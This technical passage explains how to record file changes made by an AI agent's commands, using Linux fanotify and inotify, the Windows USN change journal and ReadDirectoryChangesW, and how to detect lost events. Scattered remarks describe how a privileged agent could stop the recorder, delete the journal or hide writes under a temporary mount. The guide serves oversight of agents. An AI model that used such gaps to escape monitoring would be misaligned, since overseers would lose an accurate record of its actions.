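On a shared server, a recorder with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` that uses a filesystem mark raises a privacy concern because it also receives file names from other users' directories, including ones Ana isn't allowed to open. It is safer to have a small privileged service receive the events and pass on only those from the workspace.

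### An agent in a container

People often run agents in containers to limit the damage the agents can do. Many containers use a user namespace, a kernel feature that gives a process the administrator's capabilities inside the container but not outside it. Before Linux 6.16, a process with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` only inside such a namespace could not set a filesystem mark.

Goldstein (2025), in *fanotify*, relaxed the rule, and the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'fsnotify_for_v6.16-rc1'* brought the change into Linux 6.16. A process may now set a mount or filesystem mark if it meets two conditions:

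- It has `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in the user namespace where the notification group was created.
- It has `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in the user namespace where the filesystem itself was first mounted.

The version of Linux man-pages from May 2026 still gives the older rule, under which such a process may set only inode marks.

The second condition rules out the most common arrangement. Suppose Ana's computer mounts its disk at startup and the container shows `/home/ana/shop` as `/workspace`. The filesystem belongs to the host, so a recorder inside the container gets `EPERM`. Mounting the directory again inside the container doesn't help, because the kernel checks the owner of the filesystem, not of the mount.

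The permitted case is tmpfs, a filesystem that keeps its files in memory and that a process can mount inside its own user namespace. Goldstein (2025) added a test to the kernel's source, in *selftests/fs/mount-notify*, that creates a new user namespace and tries both cases. The test passes only if the kernel accepts every type of mark on a tmpfs mounted inside the namespace and refuses a filesystem mark on the original root filesystem. It doesn't check whether events about files then arrive.

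To use this, Ana's container would mount a tmpfs at `/workspace`, copy the project into it, start the recorder and then start the agent. A process inside the namespace has to mount the tmpfs, because one mounted by the host belongs to the host. The project must fit in memory, and someone has to copy the results out before the container stops. The agent's commands never touch Ana's own copy, so she can compare the results with it before accepting any changes.

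The alternative is to run the recorder outside the container:

| Workspace | Recorder | Filesystem mark |
|---|---|---|
| On the host's disk, shared with the container | On the host, with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` | Works, and covers the container's changes |
| On the host's disk, shared with the container | In the container, with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` only there | Fails with `EPERM` |
| On a tmpfs mounted in the container | In the container, with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` there | Works from Linux 6.16 |

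For most users the first row is the best choice. It needs no copying, it works on older kernels, and the agent cannot stop the recorder. If the recorder ran beside the agent in the container, an agent with administrator rights there could stop it. Giving the container `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` on the host would also make the mark work, but it would give the agent's commands many of the powers the container was meant to withhold.

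The container's `/workspace` is a bind mount, a second mount of the same files. A mount mark on the host's `/home` would therefore miss every write the agent makes through `/workspace`, while a filesystem mark would report them all.

### Leaving out the rest of the disk

A filesystem mark on `/home` also produces events for writes by Ana's browser, her mail program and every other program that writes there. The recorder can discard these events by checking the directory's handle against its table of workspace directories and the file's handle against its list of workspace files. But the unwanted events still take up space in the queue.

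To stop them earlier, a program can use an ignore mask, which lists events that the kernel should not report for a particular object. The call below silences a browser cache, with `events` standing for the same events as in the main mark:

```
fanotify_mark(fd, FAN_MARK_ADD | FAN_MARK_IGNORE_SURV | FAN_MARK_EVICTABLE,
              events | FAN_EVENT_ON_CHILD | FAN_ONDIR,
              AT_FDCWD, "/home/ana/.cache/browser")
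```

`FAN_MARK_IGNORE_SURV` keeps the ignore mask in force after a file changes. `FAN_EVENT_ON_CHILD` extends the mask to the files in the directory, and `FAN_ONDIR` extends it to events about subdirectories. The mask does not cover the contents of subdirectories, so each subdirectory needs its own mark.

Thousands of such marks would normally keep thousands of inodes in memory. `FAN_MARK_EVICTABLE` lets the kernel drop an inode when memory runs short, which also removes the mark. The Linux man-pages describe a method that still works when marks are lost. The listener starts with no ignore masks and adds an evictable one to a directory whenever it receives an unwanted event from there. If the kernel drops the mark, the listener adds it again after the next unwanted event.

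Ignore masks can also hide changes that matter. A mark belongs to the directory's inode and survives a rename within the mount. If the agent moves an ignored directory from `/home/ana/downloads` into `shop`, the kernel keeps suppressing events from it. When a directory arrives in the workspace, the recorder should therefore remove any ignore masks from it and its subdirectories, then list their contents. Hard links cause a similar problem, because an ignore mask on `archive` would hide writes made through the price list's second name.

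Putting the workspace on its own filesystem avoids most of this. That filesystem can be a separate partition or a disk image mounted at `/home/ana/shop`. The filesystem mark then covers only the workspace, and no file in the workspace can have a hard link outside it. However, `mv` between the workspace and the rest of `/home` becomes a copy followed by a deletion, so the feed shows a new file instead of a move.

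One filesystem mark may also cover too little. If `/tmp` is a separate filesystem, the recorder needs a second mark to record the agent's changes there. A command with enough privileges could also mount a new filesystem over part of the workspace. Since Linux 6.14, fanotify has been able to report when mounts appear and disappear, but only to a separate notification group that cannot receive file events.

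### Filesystems that refuse marks

To report handles, fanotify needs two things from a filesystem: a way to encode a handle, and an identifier for the filesystem, called an fsid, that tells it apart from others. Where either is missing or ambiguous, `fanotify_mark` fails:

| Error | Typical cause | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| `EXDEV` | The path is in a btrfs subvolume | Inode marks within one subvolume |
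| `ENODEV` | The filesystem reports an fsid of zero, as FUSE filesystems may | From Linux 6.8, inode marks in a group used for that filesystem only |
| `EOPNOTSUPP` | The filesystem cannot encode file handles | inotify |

The btrfs case affects ordinary desktops because some distributions put `/home` in a subvolume, a part of a btrfs filesystem that behaves much like a filesystem of its own. The kernel refuses a filesystem mark on a subvolume because its fsid differs from that of the filesystem's root. The documented condition suggests that the kernel would accept a mark on the top level, which an administrator can mount separately. This would need testing to confirm that events from the subvolume arrive.

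FUSE lets an ordinary program provide a filesystem, such as a directory that Ana mounts from a server with `sshfs`. inotify needs neither file handles nor an fsid, so it remains available in all three cases.

Container engines commonly use overlayfs, which presents a read-only image and a writable layer as one directory tree. The Linux man-pages do not list overlayfs among the filesystems that refuse marks, but the same requirements apply. From Linux 6.5, a program can call `name_to_handle_at` with the flag `AT_HANDLE_FID` to check whether a filesystem can report events with handles. If the call succeeds, the recorder should set the mark, create and delete a scratch file, and check that both events arrive.

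The rule on user namespaces applies to overlayfs too. If the host mounted the container's overlayfs, a recorder inside the container cannot put a filesystem mark on it. If an engine mounted it inside the container's own user namespace, it meets the ownership condition, and only the handles and the fsid remain in doubt. The simplest option is to keep the project on a shared host directory or a tmpfs instead. The overlayfs then receives only the changes the agent makes elsewhere in the container, such as packages it installs under `/usr`.

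## Reading the Windows change journal

Unlike the two Linux feeds, the change journal can be read after the agent's command has finished. Microsoft's *Change Journals* gives this as one reason for the design, noting that a backup program that relies on live notifications has to run at all times.

### How the volume stores its records

Each NTFS volume has its own journal file, `$Extend\$UsnJrnl`. A record's USN is its byte offset in that file, so later records have higher USNs and NTFS can go straight to any record. According to Cooperstein and Richter, NTFS writes the journal in 4 KB blocks of 30 or 40 records, and no record crosses a block boundary. The gaps between USNs are therefore uneven, and a gap doesn't mean that a record is missing.

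NTFS also stores the USN of each file's latest journal record in the file's Master File Table entry. A program that monitors only `notes.txt` can compare that number with a USN from before the agent's command, without reading the journal. `fsutil usn readdata notes.txt` prints the file's stored USN.

The change journal is separate from `$LogFile`. Trail of Bits' *Real-time file monitoring on Windows with osquery* (2020) explains that NTFS uses `$LogFile` to keep the details it needs to undo operations after a crash.

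### Recording one command

Suppose Ana has the same project on a Windows machine, in `C:\Users\ana\shop`. A recorder can find out what one command did in six steps:

1. It opens the volume by passing the name `\\.\C:` to `CreateFile`, the Windows function that opens files and devices.
2. It sends the volume the request `FSCTL_QUERY_USN_JOURNAL`. The answer includes the journal's identifier and `NextUsn`, the USN of the next record that NTFS will write. The recorder saves both.
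3. The agent's command runs.
4. The recorder queries the journal again. The new `NextUsn` marks the end of the period.
5. It sends `FSCTL_READ_USN_JOURNAL` with the saved USN as the starting point. Windows fills a buffer with one USN, followed by records. That USN is where the next read should start, so the recorder repeats this step until it reaches the end of the period.
6. It keeps the records that belong to the workspace.

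The request in step 5 has these fields:

```
StartUsn           the saved NextUsn
ReasonMask         0xFFFFFFFF   (every kind of change)
ReturnOnlyOnClose  0            (all records)
Timeout            0
BytesToWaitFor     0            (return at once if there are no more)
UsnJournalID       the saved identifier
MinMajorVersion    2
MaxMajorVersion    3
```

The recorder needs the identifier as well as the USN because an administrator can delete the journal and create a new one, in which USNs start again from zero. If the identifier no longer matches, the read fails.

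Setting `ReturnOnlyOnClose` to 1 shortens the output because Windows then returns only the summary it writes when a file closes. These summaries omit the order of the changes and the old names of renamed files, so a recorder should set it to 0 to get the earlier records too.

If the command leaves a process running in the background, the recorder can resume reading an hour later from where it stopped. It should not wait too long, because NTFS deletes the oldest records once the journal exceeds its size limit.

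An administrator can follow the same procedure without writing a program:

```
fsutil usn queryjournal C:
   (run the agent's command)
fsutil usn readjournal C: startusn=<Next Usn from the first command>
```

The sample code in Barré's *Reading USN Journal with .NET* finds the starting point another way. It writes a small file, requests that file's latest record, and reads forward from that record's USN.

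The journal covers the whole volume, so the output also includes records from Ana's browser, Windows Update and everything else that writes to `C:`. The records therefore need filtering, but they can also show damage outside the workspace, elsewhere on `C:`. For changes on `D:`, the recorder has to repeat the procedure with that volume's journal.

### What a record contains

Microsoft's *USN_RECORD_V2 structure (winioctl.h)* defines the ordinary record. These are the fields that a recorder uses most:

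| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `Usn` | The record's position in the journal |
| `TimeStamp` | The time of the record in UTC, in units of 100 nanoseconds |
| `FileReferenceNumber` | The number of the changed file or directory |
| `ParentFileReferenceNumber` | The number of the directory that contains it |
| `FileName` | Its name, without a path |
| `Reason` | The reason flags: bits for the kinds of change |
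| `FileAttributes` | Its attributes, including whether it is a directory |
| `SourceInfo` | An optional label that a program can put on its own changes |

A record about `notes.txt` takes 80 bytes: 60 for the fixed fields, 18 for the nine-character name and 2 for padding. Unlike an inotify event, it has a timestamp and a number that identifies the file under any of its names. A recorder can use this number, as it can a fanotify file handle, to recognise a file written through another hard link. The record has no field for the process or user that made the change.

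Version 3 of the record has the same fields, but its file reference numbers are 128 bits long instead of 64, which the newer filesystem ReFS needs. A program reading the journal must check each record's version before interpreting the rest.

The next table lists the main reason flags. Their full names begin with `USN_REASON_`.

| Flag | What a program did | Typical command |
|---|---|---|
| `FILE_CREATE` | Created a file or directory | `mkdir build` |
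| `DATA_EXTEND` | Made a file longer | `echo x >> notes.txt` |
| `DATA_OVERWRITE` | Wrote over existing data | An update to a database |
| `DATA_TRUNCATION` | Made a file shorter | `echo x > notes.txt` |
| `BASIC_INFO_CHANGE` | Changed attributes or timestamps | `attrib +r notes.txt` |
| `SECURITY_CHANGE` | Changed access rights | `icacls` |
| `HARD_LINK_CHANGE` | Added or removed a hard link | `mklink /H` |
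| `RENAME_OLD_NAME`, `RENAME_NEW_NAME` | Renamed or moved a file or directory | `ren`, `move` |
| `FILE_DELETE` | Deleted a file or directory | `del notes.txt` |
| `CLOSE` | Closed the file after a change | The end of most commands |

An NTFS file can also hold extra data in named streams, which an ordinary directory listing doesn't show. Changes to them have their own flags, such as `NAMED_DATA_OVERWRITE`. A recorder that checks only the flags in the table would miss the change when an agent's script stores data in a named stream of `notes.txt`.

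The journal records explicit actions but omits some of their side effects. Writing to a file changes its modification time, but the record flags only the write. `BASIC_INFO_CHANGE` therefore means a program deliberately set a timestamp or attribute, as an archive tool does when it restores the original dates of unpacked files.

Opening a file, even for writing, adds no record to the journal, and neither does reading it. The journal therefore can't show that a command read a password file and sent it to a server.

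### How reason flags accumulate

NTFS keeps a set of reason flags for each open file, which starts empty when a program first opens the file. When a program makes a kind of change not yet in the set, NTFS adds its flag and writes a record containing the whole set so far. Repeating the same kind of change adds no flag or record. When the last program closes the file, NTFS writes a final record with all the flags and `CLOSE`, and the next change starts a new set.

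Microsoft illustrates this with a program that makes five changes to a file and then closes it:

| Action | Flags in the new record |
|---|---|
| Write to the file | `DATA_OVERWRITE` |
| Set its timestamp | `DATA_OVERWRITE`, `BASIC_INFO_CHANGE` |
| Write again | No new record |
| Truncate it | `DATA_OVERWRITE`, `BASIC_INFO_CHANGE`, `DATA_TRUNCATION` |
| Write again | No new record |
| Close it | `DATA_OVERWRITE`, `BASIC_INFO_CHANGE`, `DATA_TRUNCATION`, `CLOSE` |

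The six actions produce four records. A reader can compare each record with the previous one to tell that the first write came before the new timestamp, and the timestamp before the truncation. The second and third writes add no records, so the same four would appear if the program had written once or a thousand times. They also don't show whether it wrote anything after the truncation. The final record by itself shows only which kinds of change occurred, not their order.

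The number of records therefore depends on how often programs open and close a file. Three runs of `echo x >> notes.txt` produce three sets of records, each with its own timestamps, while a script that opens `notes.txt` once and appends a thousand lines produces one set.

Accumulation can also hide a change for a while. Suppose Ana's development server keeps the database `shop.db` open and overwrote part of it before the agent started, so the file's set of flags already includes `DATA_OVERWRITE`. If the agent's script then overwrites other rows, NTFS has no new flag to add and writes no record. The final record appears only when both the script and the server have closed the file, perhaps hours later, and its flags would be the same if the script had never run. inotify would have reported the script's write.

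The reverse error is possible. If the server closes `shop.db` while the agent's command is running, the journal adds a record with `DATA_OVERWRITE` during that period, even though the overwriting happened earlier. A reader can detect this because a flag first set during the period normally gets its own record before the closing one.

The simplest precaution is to stop other programs that hold workspace files open, then save the first USN. Where that isn't practical, a recorder can open such a file and issue `FSCTL_WRITE_USN_CLOSE_RECORD` on it. NTFS then immediately writes a close record and clears the file's accumulated change reasons, while the file stays open. The next overwrite produces a new record, although the server may have made that overwrite.

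### From reference numbers to a path

A record includes the file's name, such as `log.txt`, and its parent directory's reference number, but no path. On a running system, a program can open the directory by passing that number to `OpenFileById`, get the directory's path with `GetFinalPathNameByHandle`, and append the file's name.

Looking up the file's own number gives the file's present location. If the command edited `notes.txt` and later moved it to another directory, the edit would appear under the new path. For this reason, an open-source journal reader, Bernacchia's *ntfs_reader/journal.rs* (2022), looks up the parent directory first. If the parent no longer exists, it looks up the file's own number, and if that fails too, it returns the bare name. Its output doesn't show which method produced a path, so a path from the fallback can look as reliable as the others.

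The lookup fails once the parent is gone because the recorded reference number no longer matches the parent's old entry in the Master File Table. *NTFS Usnjrnl Rewind* (Khatri, 2024) explains that a 64-bit reference consists of a 48-bit entry number, which is a position in the table, and a 16-bit sequence number. When a program deletes a file or directory, NTFS raises the entry's sequence number and can later reuse the entry. In Khatri's example, a file's parent was entry 983 with sequence number 4. By the time of the investigation, entry 983 had sequence number 6 and belonged to something else, so ordinary tools printed "UNKNOWN" for the path.

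A parent directory that still exists but has moved is more dangerous, because the lookup succeeds and gives the wrong path. In another of Khatri's cases, someone deleted `1.exe` from `C:\Users\bee\temp`, and `temp` later moved to the root of the drive. Tools that used the current Master File Table reported the file as `C:\temp\1.exe`.

Khatri's remedy is to read the journal backwards. Suppose `shop` contains a directory `build`, left over from an earlier session, with one file in it. The agent runs `rmdir /s /q build`, and the journal receives roughly these records, with reference numbers written as entry and sequence:

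```
USN     file    parent   name      reasons
40960   951-7   950-4    log.txt   FILE_DELETE, CLOSE
41040   950-4   812-2    build     FILE_DELETE, CLOSE
```

Windows deletes a directory's contents before the directory itself, so a program that reads forward meets `log.txt` first and cannot find directory 950-4. A program that reads backwards works as follows:

1. It starts with the present state of the volume, where 812-2 is `C:\Users\ana\shop`.
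2. The last record shows that 950-4 was `build`, inside 812-2. The program adds `C:\Users\ana\shop\build` to its table.
3. The record before it concerns `log.txt` in 950-4. The program now has the full path, `C:\Users\ana\shop\build\log.txt`.

When the program reaches a rename, it restores the old name and parent directory, so that earlier records get the path that was correct at the time. The method works if the journal has no gaps between the records of interest and the present state. It suits an investigator who starts after the changes were made and set nothing up beforehand.

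A recorder that starts before the command can read forward instead, keeping a table of directories as a fanotify recorder does. Cooperstein and Richter recommend storing a name and a parent number for each entry instead of a full path. When a command renames the directory `data`, NTFS writes records only for `data`, and the recorder can correct the paths of everything inside it by changing that one entry. Trail of Bits added a similar table of directory names to osquery, a monitoring tool, partly to avoid opening a directory for every record.

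The recorder can use the same table to keep only the records that belong to the workspace, which are those whose parent numbers lead up to `shop`. It should check each record against the table as it stood at the time of the record, or it will lose the history of any directory that the agent later moved out. Like a fanotify filesystem mark, the journal covers a new directory from the start, so it also records short-lived files inside it.

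### Which parts of a file changed

Ordinary records don't show where in a file a program wrote. Windows 8.1 and Windows Server 2012 R2 introduced range tracking, which adds this information in version 4 records. According to Microsoft's *USN_RECORD_V4 structure (winioctl.h)*, each of these records lists extents, with the offset and length of each changed part. It has no file name or timestamp, but one or more version 4 records are always followed by a version 3 record with the `CLOSE` flag, which supplies both. A reader has to set `MaxMajorVersion` to 4 to receive version 4 records.

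The detail in the extents depends on two settings, the chunk size and a file-size threshold. Microsoft's *USN_TRACK_MODIFIED_RANGES structure (winioctl.h)* explains that changing a single byte marks its whole chunk as modified. NTFS writes no version 4 records for files smaller than the threshold. With 16 KB chunks and a 1 MB threshold, a script that changes one byte in a 5 MB database produces a 16 KB extent, while an edit to a 20 KB source file produces no extents.

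Range tracking is most useful for databases, disk images and other large files. The extents don't contain the old or new data, but if Ana has a saved copy of the 5 MB database, the recorder needs to compare only one chunk to find the changed byte.

Range tracking is off by default, although Microsoft's *Tracking modified ranges of a file* warns that other Windows components may turn it on. An administrator can enable it with `fsutil usn enablerangetracking`. After that, later calls can only lower the chunk size and the threshold, and the only way to turn tracking off is to delete the journal, which also removes the history that backup and indexing programs rely on.

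### Rights and filesystems

Microsoft's *Using the Change Journal Identifier* requires membership of the Administrators group to query the journal or perform any other operation on it. However, current Windows seems to allow limited reading without those rights. Barré describes an unprivileged mode in which a program can read the journal but not alter it, and in which file names may be missing. Barré's library, *Meziantou.Framework.Win32.ChangeJournal*, has an option for this mode, and NuGet lists a release from April 2026.

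When names are missing, the recorder can still identify files that existed before the command by matching their reference numbers against its earlier listing. It can also look up new files that still exist. But for a file that the command created and deleted, it would have only the reference number. For a full record, a better approach is to have a small privileged service read the journal and pass on only the workspace's records, as with a filesystem mark on Linux.

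The agent itself should run without administrator rights. Otherwise one of its commands could delete the journal with `fsutil usn deletejournal`.

Whether a journal exists at all depends on where the workspace is:

| Location of the workspace | Change journal |
|---|---|
| NTFS or ReFS on desktop Windows | On by default since Windows Vista |
| NTFS or ReFS on Windows Server | Available, but off by default |
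| FAT or exFAT, as on many USB sticks | None |
| A network share | Not readable through the share |
| The Linux filesystem of WSL 2 | Records only changes to the disk image |

The defaults in the first two rows come from Microsoft's *Appendix A*, a set of notes on its file-system protocols. If `fsutil usn queryjournal` shows that no journal is active, an administrator can create one with `fsutil usn createjournal`, but the new journal will contain only changes made after its creation. The last row concerns agents that run in WSL 2, which provides a Linux system inside Windows. WSL 2 keeps its Linux files in one disk image, so the recorder should use inotify or fanotify inside the Linux system.

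### ReadDirectoryChangesW

Windows can also report changes as they happen, through the function `ReadDirectoryChangesW`. A program opens a directory, and one call can cover the whole tree below it. According to Microsoft's *ReadDirectoryChangesW function (winbase.h)*, the program needs only permission to list that directory.

| | Change journal | `ReadDirectoryChangesW` |
|---|---|---|
| When the program must run | It can start after the command | Before and during the command |
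| What it covers | A whole volume | One directory or directory tree |
| Rights for a full record | Administrator | Permission to list the directory |
| Names | A bare name and a parent number | A path relative to the directory |
| Network shares | No | Yes, with SMB 3.0 |
| When changes exceed the space | NTFS deletes the oldest records | Windows discards the whole buffer |

Windows allocates a buffer at the first call to `ReadDirectoryChangesW` and stores changes in it between calls. If a command makes more changes than fit, the function either succeeds and returns zero bytes or fails with `ERROR_NOTIFY_ENUM_DIR`. In both cases the program has to list the tree again. Microsoft (2011) explains that the function is meant to keep a directory listing up to date, and a new listing is adequate for that purpose. But a new listing is a poor substitute for lost changes in a record of an agent's actions.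 `npm install` can fill the buffer, and the discarded changes may include the deletion of a file that no later listing will show.

The function is still useful alongside the journal because a harness without administrator rights can use it to show changes as they happen. A privileged service can read the journal afterwards for a more complete record.

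## Detecting lost events and recovering from them

A recorder can detect some losses from the feed. When an inotify or fanotify queue overflows, the kernel adds an event that marks the gap. When a Windows program asks for journal records that NTFS has deleted, the read fails. The recorder can find other losses only by checking the files.

### When a Linux queue fills up

Each inotify instance and each fanotify group has its own queue, which holds up to 16,384 unread events by default. When the queue is full, the kernel drops new events and adds an overflow event, `IN_Q_OVERFLOW` or `FAN_Q_OVERFLOW`, which doesn't include how many events were dropped or which files they concerned. The recorder has to check for this event. One of the example programs in the fanotify manual page from Linux man-pages deliberately ignores it, so a recorder copied from that example would lose events without reporting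 the loss.

Suppose a command causes 100,000 events a second, none of which merge, while the recorder is busy computing a checksum and reads nothing. The queue lasts 16,384 / 100,000 = 0.16 seconds. If the recorder keeps reading, but too slowly, the queue lasts longer:

```
time to overflow = queue limit / (events arriving − events read, per second)
```

The next table applies this to a two-second burst of 200,000 events, the number that installing 50,000 files would cause at four events per file.

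| Events read per second | Queue fills after | Events lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 s | 183,616 |
| 60,000 | 0.41 s | 63,616 |
| 90,000 | 1.64 s | 3,616 |
| 100,000 | Never | 0 |

One overflow event can stand for several gaps. The kernel source file *notification.c* (Paris, 2008) shows why. In Linux 6.19, the kernel adds an overflow event only if the previous one is no longer in the queue:

1. The queue fills. The kernel drops an event and puts an overflow event at the end of the queue.
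2. The recorder reads 1,000 events from the front. New events now fit in behind the overflow event.
3. The queue fills again. The kernel drops more events but adds no second overflow event, because the first is still unread.

The events on either side of the second gap therefore look continuous. Once the recorder has read the overflow event, any further loss produces another overflow event. The recorder should wait until then to start its rescan, and should treat everything in the queue at that moment as incomplete.

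### A larger queue or a faster reader

An administrator can raise the inotify queue limit in `/proc/sys/fs/inotify/max_queued_events` and, since Linux 5.13, the fanotify limit in `/proc/sys/fs/fanotify/max_queued_events`. The kernel applies the value when a program creates its inotify instance or fanotify group, so a change only affects recorders started afterwards. A privileged fanotify listener can also remove its limit with the flag `FAN_UNLIMITED_QUEUE`.

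The price is kernel memory. In 2018, Kara put it at 32 bytes per event on a 64-bit machine, but fanotify events have since gained names and file handles. The table below assumes 200 bytes per event and a recorder that has stopped reading:

| Queue limit | Lasts at 100,000 events a second | Kernel memory when full |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.16 s | 3.3 MB |
| 262,144 | 2.6 s | 52 MB |
| 1,048,576 | 10.5 s | 210 MB |
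| None | Until memory runs out | Grows by 20 MB a second |

Butt (2018) warned that a huge or unlimited queue with a slow listener can leave the whole machine short of memory. Butt's patch counts the memory used by events against the listener's memory group, a set of processes with a shared memory limit. A later fix, which Butt describes in *memcg, fsnotify*, keeps this accounting from triggering the kernel's out-of-memory killer in the listener's group. Without that fix, the kernel might have killed the recorder when an agent's command changed enough files.

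On a development machine, 52 MB is a reasonable amount of memory to use to avoid losing events during a two-second pause. An unlimited queue is riskier, because a recorder that hangs will keep using more memory until someone notices.

A larger queue doesn't help if the recorder always reads events more slowly than they arrive. One thread should only read and store events, leaving path lookups and checksums to another. Tarjan (2026), in *[PATCH v11 11/12] fsmonitor*, adds tests for a program that uses inotify to tell Git which files may have changed. According to a later version of the patch series, the program checks for events in a loop with a 50-millisecond timeout to keep the queue short.

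A harness can also pause the command before the queue overflows, because it started the command. The `FIONREAD` request returns the number of unread bytes in an inotify queue. At 32 bytes per event, that is about 262,000 when a queue of the default size is half full. The harness could stop the command's processes at that point and resume them once the recorder has caught up. At 100,000 events a second, the other half fills in 0.08 seconds, so the harness would have to check the queue every few milliseconds.

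### When NTFS deletes old records

The USN journal is a file on disk, so a short burst of changes does not overflow it, but records are lost if the program reading it waits too long. Two settings, the maximum size and the allocation delta, control when NTFS removes records. Microsoft's *Creating, Modifying, and Deleting a Change Journal* explains that the journal may grow past its maximum size. NTFS examines the journal at regular checkpoints, and if its size exceeds the maximum plus the delta, NTFS removes the oldest records in units of the delta.

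Windows 10 typically sets a maximum of 32,768 KB and a delta of 4,096 KB, according to harryray2 and void, in *Maximum and allocation delta size*, a forum thread about the search tool Everything. A typical record takes about 100 bytes, according to Cooperstein and Richter. At 30 or 40 records per block, a journal of that size holds:

```
32,768 KB / 4 KB per block  =   8,192 blocks
8,192 blocks × 30 records   = 245,760 records
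8,192 blocks × 40 records   = 327,680 records
```

The last column of the next table uses the lower figure.

| Maximum size | Records | Lasts at 1,000 records a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 MB | 61,000 to 82,000 | 1 minute |
| 32 MB | 246,000 to 328,000 | 4 minutes |
| 128 MB | 983,000 to 1,311,000 | 16 minutes |

In another thread on the voidtools forum, Everything's developer gives a more cautious estimate of 1 KB per entry, or about 30,000 file changes in 32 MB. The estimates differ partly because one change can take several records. A new file that a program creates, fills and closes takes at least three, so 32 MB covers roughly 82,000 to 109,000 such files.

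Ana can measure her own machine instead of relying on either estimate. USNs are byte offsets, so the difference between two values of `NextUsn` is the number of bytes that NTFS added to the journal in between. If one build adds 12 MB, a 32 MB journal holds fewer than three builds. An administrator can enlarge an active journal without losing its records, for example to 128 MB:

```
fsutil usn createjournal m=134217728 a=8388608 C:
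```

This costs disk space, not kernel memory, so it is an easier choice than a larger queue on Linux.

### How a journal reader notices a gap

A reader that asks for deleted records gets the error `ERROR_JOURNAL_ENTRY_DELETED`, according to Microsoft's *READ_USN_JOURNAL_DATA_V0 structure (winioctl.h)*. However, a starting USN of zero means the oldest record still in the journal and never causes this error. A recorder that falls back to zero after a failed read will therefore get a history that looks complete but is missing its beginning.

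The recorder can also query the journal and compare `FirstUsn`, the oldest USN it can still read, with the USN it saved before the command. If `FirstUsn` is higher, the difference is the size of the loss. For example, if the saved USN was 52,428,800 and `FirstUsn` is now 60,817,408, the recorder has lost 8 MB of journal, or between 61,000 and 82,000 records.

A changed journal identifier is a more serious sign, because somebody may have deleted the journal. Deletion resets the USN stored with each file to zero, and while it is in progress, attempts to read the journal fail with `ERROR_JOURNAL_DELETE_IN_PROGRESS`. If an agent with administrator rights deleted the journal, these signs may be the only evidence of its other changes.

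NTFS can also assign a new identifier to an existing journal when its records may be unusable. Microsoft's example is a volume, such as a removable disk, that moves to a different version of NTFS and back. The USNs continue from where they were, so a saved USN still looks plausible. The `LowestValidUsn` field shows where the journal's current instance begins, and changes from before that point may be missing, according to Microsoft's *USN_JOURNAL_DATA_V2 structure (winioctl.h)*.

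Cooperstein and Richter say that if the USN journal's identifier has not changed, the journal has recorded every change, even across a restart. After a crash, NTFS adds the missing close records when it next mounts the volume. Linux keeps inotify and fanotify event queues only in memory, so unread events are lost in a crash.

### Losses without a warning

An overflow event follows only when the kernel had an event to drop. In the cases below, it never created one for the recorder:

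| Cause on Linux | What a recorder can do |
|---|---|
| A program writes through a memory mapping | Compare the file's contents with the baseline |
| Another machine changes a file on a network filesystem | Run on the server, or list the files repeatedly |
| Someone mounts a filesystem over a watched directory | Compare the list of mounts before and after |
| The kernel accepts a watch but delivers no events | Test with a scratch file |
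| The recorder stops or restarts | Log every start and stop, then rescan |

Some linkers and embedded databases write through memory mappings. The recorder should therefore check every file that has an `IN_CLOSE_WRITE` event, even one without `IN_MODIFY`. These writes are harder to detect when a background process keeps its mapping after the command ends, because the close may come hours later.

According to the Linux kernel log, version 7.2 included preparatory work for the NFS server to notify clients of directory changes, but this does not by itself make those changes appear in a client's inotify queue. It is better to run the recorder on the server, once a test has shown that changes made from a client produce events there.

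If an agent with administrator rights mounts a temporary filesystem over `shop/data`, works there and then unmounts it, neither inotify nor a fanotify mark on the original filesystem reports any of this. Afterwards, `data` contains the same files as before. Checking the mount list after the command would also miss the temporary mount, so fanotify's separate reports of mounts are useful.

The fourth case occurs on overlayfs with some older kernels, where a program can add inotify watches successfully and then receive no events. Tarjan's tests first check that the filesystem delivers events, and a recorder can do the same by creating a scratch file in the workspace before the command runs. It can create a second scratch file after the command. Because inotify events arrive in order, once the second file's event appears, the recorder has read everything queued before it. The check proves only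 that the watch on that directory works, and an overflow can still have left gaps.

One recorder can also cause another to lose events silently. In *fsnotify*, Goldstein fixed a bug in which a fanotify watch on a filesystem prevented `tail -f`, which follows a growing file, from receiving its inotify events. Anyone who runs both on an old kernel should test them together.

### Merged events

The kernel merges a new inotify event into the last one in the queue if the two are identical and the monitoring program hasn't read the older one yet. This usually preserves the fact that a file changed, but loses how often. If a script appends to `notes.txt` a thousand times, the queue may contain a single `IN_MODIFY` event. If the script alternates between `notes.txt` and `app.py`, consecutive events differ, so the kernel keeps them all. The number of events therefore depends on timing as well as on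 what the script did, and the Linux man-pages warn against using it as a count of changes.

fanotify can look further back. In one version of the code, Goldstein limited the search to 128 comparisons with queued events, because long searches were slow. A later action can therefore end up in an earlier event. If a script writes to `notes.txt`, then to `app.py`, and then to `notes.txt` again, the feed may contain one event for each file, with `notes.txt` first. Goldstein noted that applications could never predict the merging well enough to rely on it. An analyst should treat the order of fanotify events as approximate when one process has acted on a file more than once.

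When the queue is full, the kernel drops a new event without first checking whether it could merge it with one already queued. An overflow may therefore have lost only duplicates, but the recorder cannot detect this and has to rescan anyway.

### The race fixed in August 2026

The kernel uses each inode's combined event mask to skip events that nobody has requested. The bug that could drop a bit from this mask needs two updates at the same time. Suppose an editor and the recorder both have marks on `data`. The editor is about to stop requesting `FAN_MODIFY`, and the recorder is about to start:

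1. The editor removes `FAN_MODIFY` from its mark. The kernel starts to recompute the combined mask and reads the recorder's mark, which does not include `FAN_MODIFY` yet.
2. The recorder adds `FAN_MODIFY` to its mark. The kernel finds the bit still set in the old combined mask and skips a second computation.
3. The first computation finishes and stores a combined mask without `FAN_MODIFY`.

Both calls succeed, but writes no longer produce the event the recorder requested. The mask stays wrong until another update makes the kernel recompute it. Youngjae Kwon, who wrote the fix, reproduced the fault with fanotify on Linux 6.12.95, and the same sequence with inotify loses `IN_MODIFY`. The kernel now recomputes the mask in these cases. Kwon marked the fix for older kernel series but noted that it needs adjustments for Linux 7.0 and earlier, so a version number alone may not show whether a machine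 has it.

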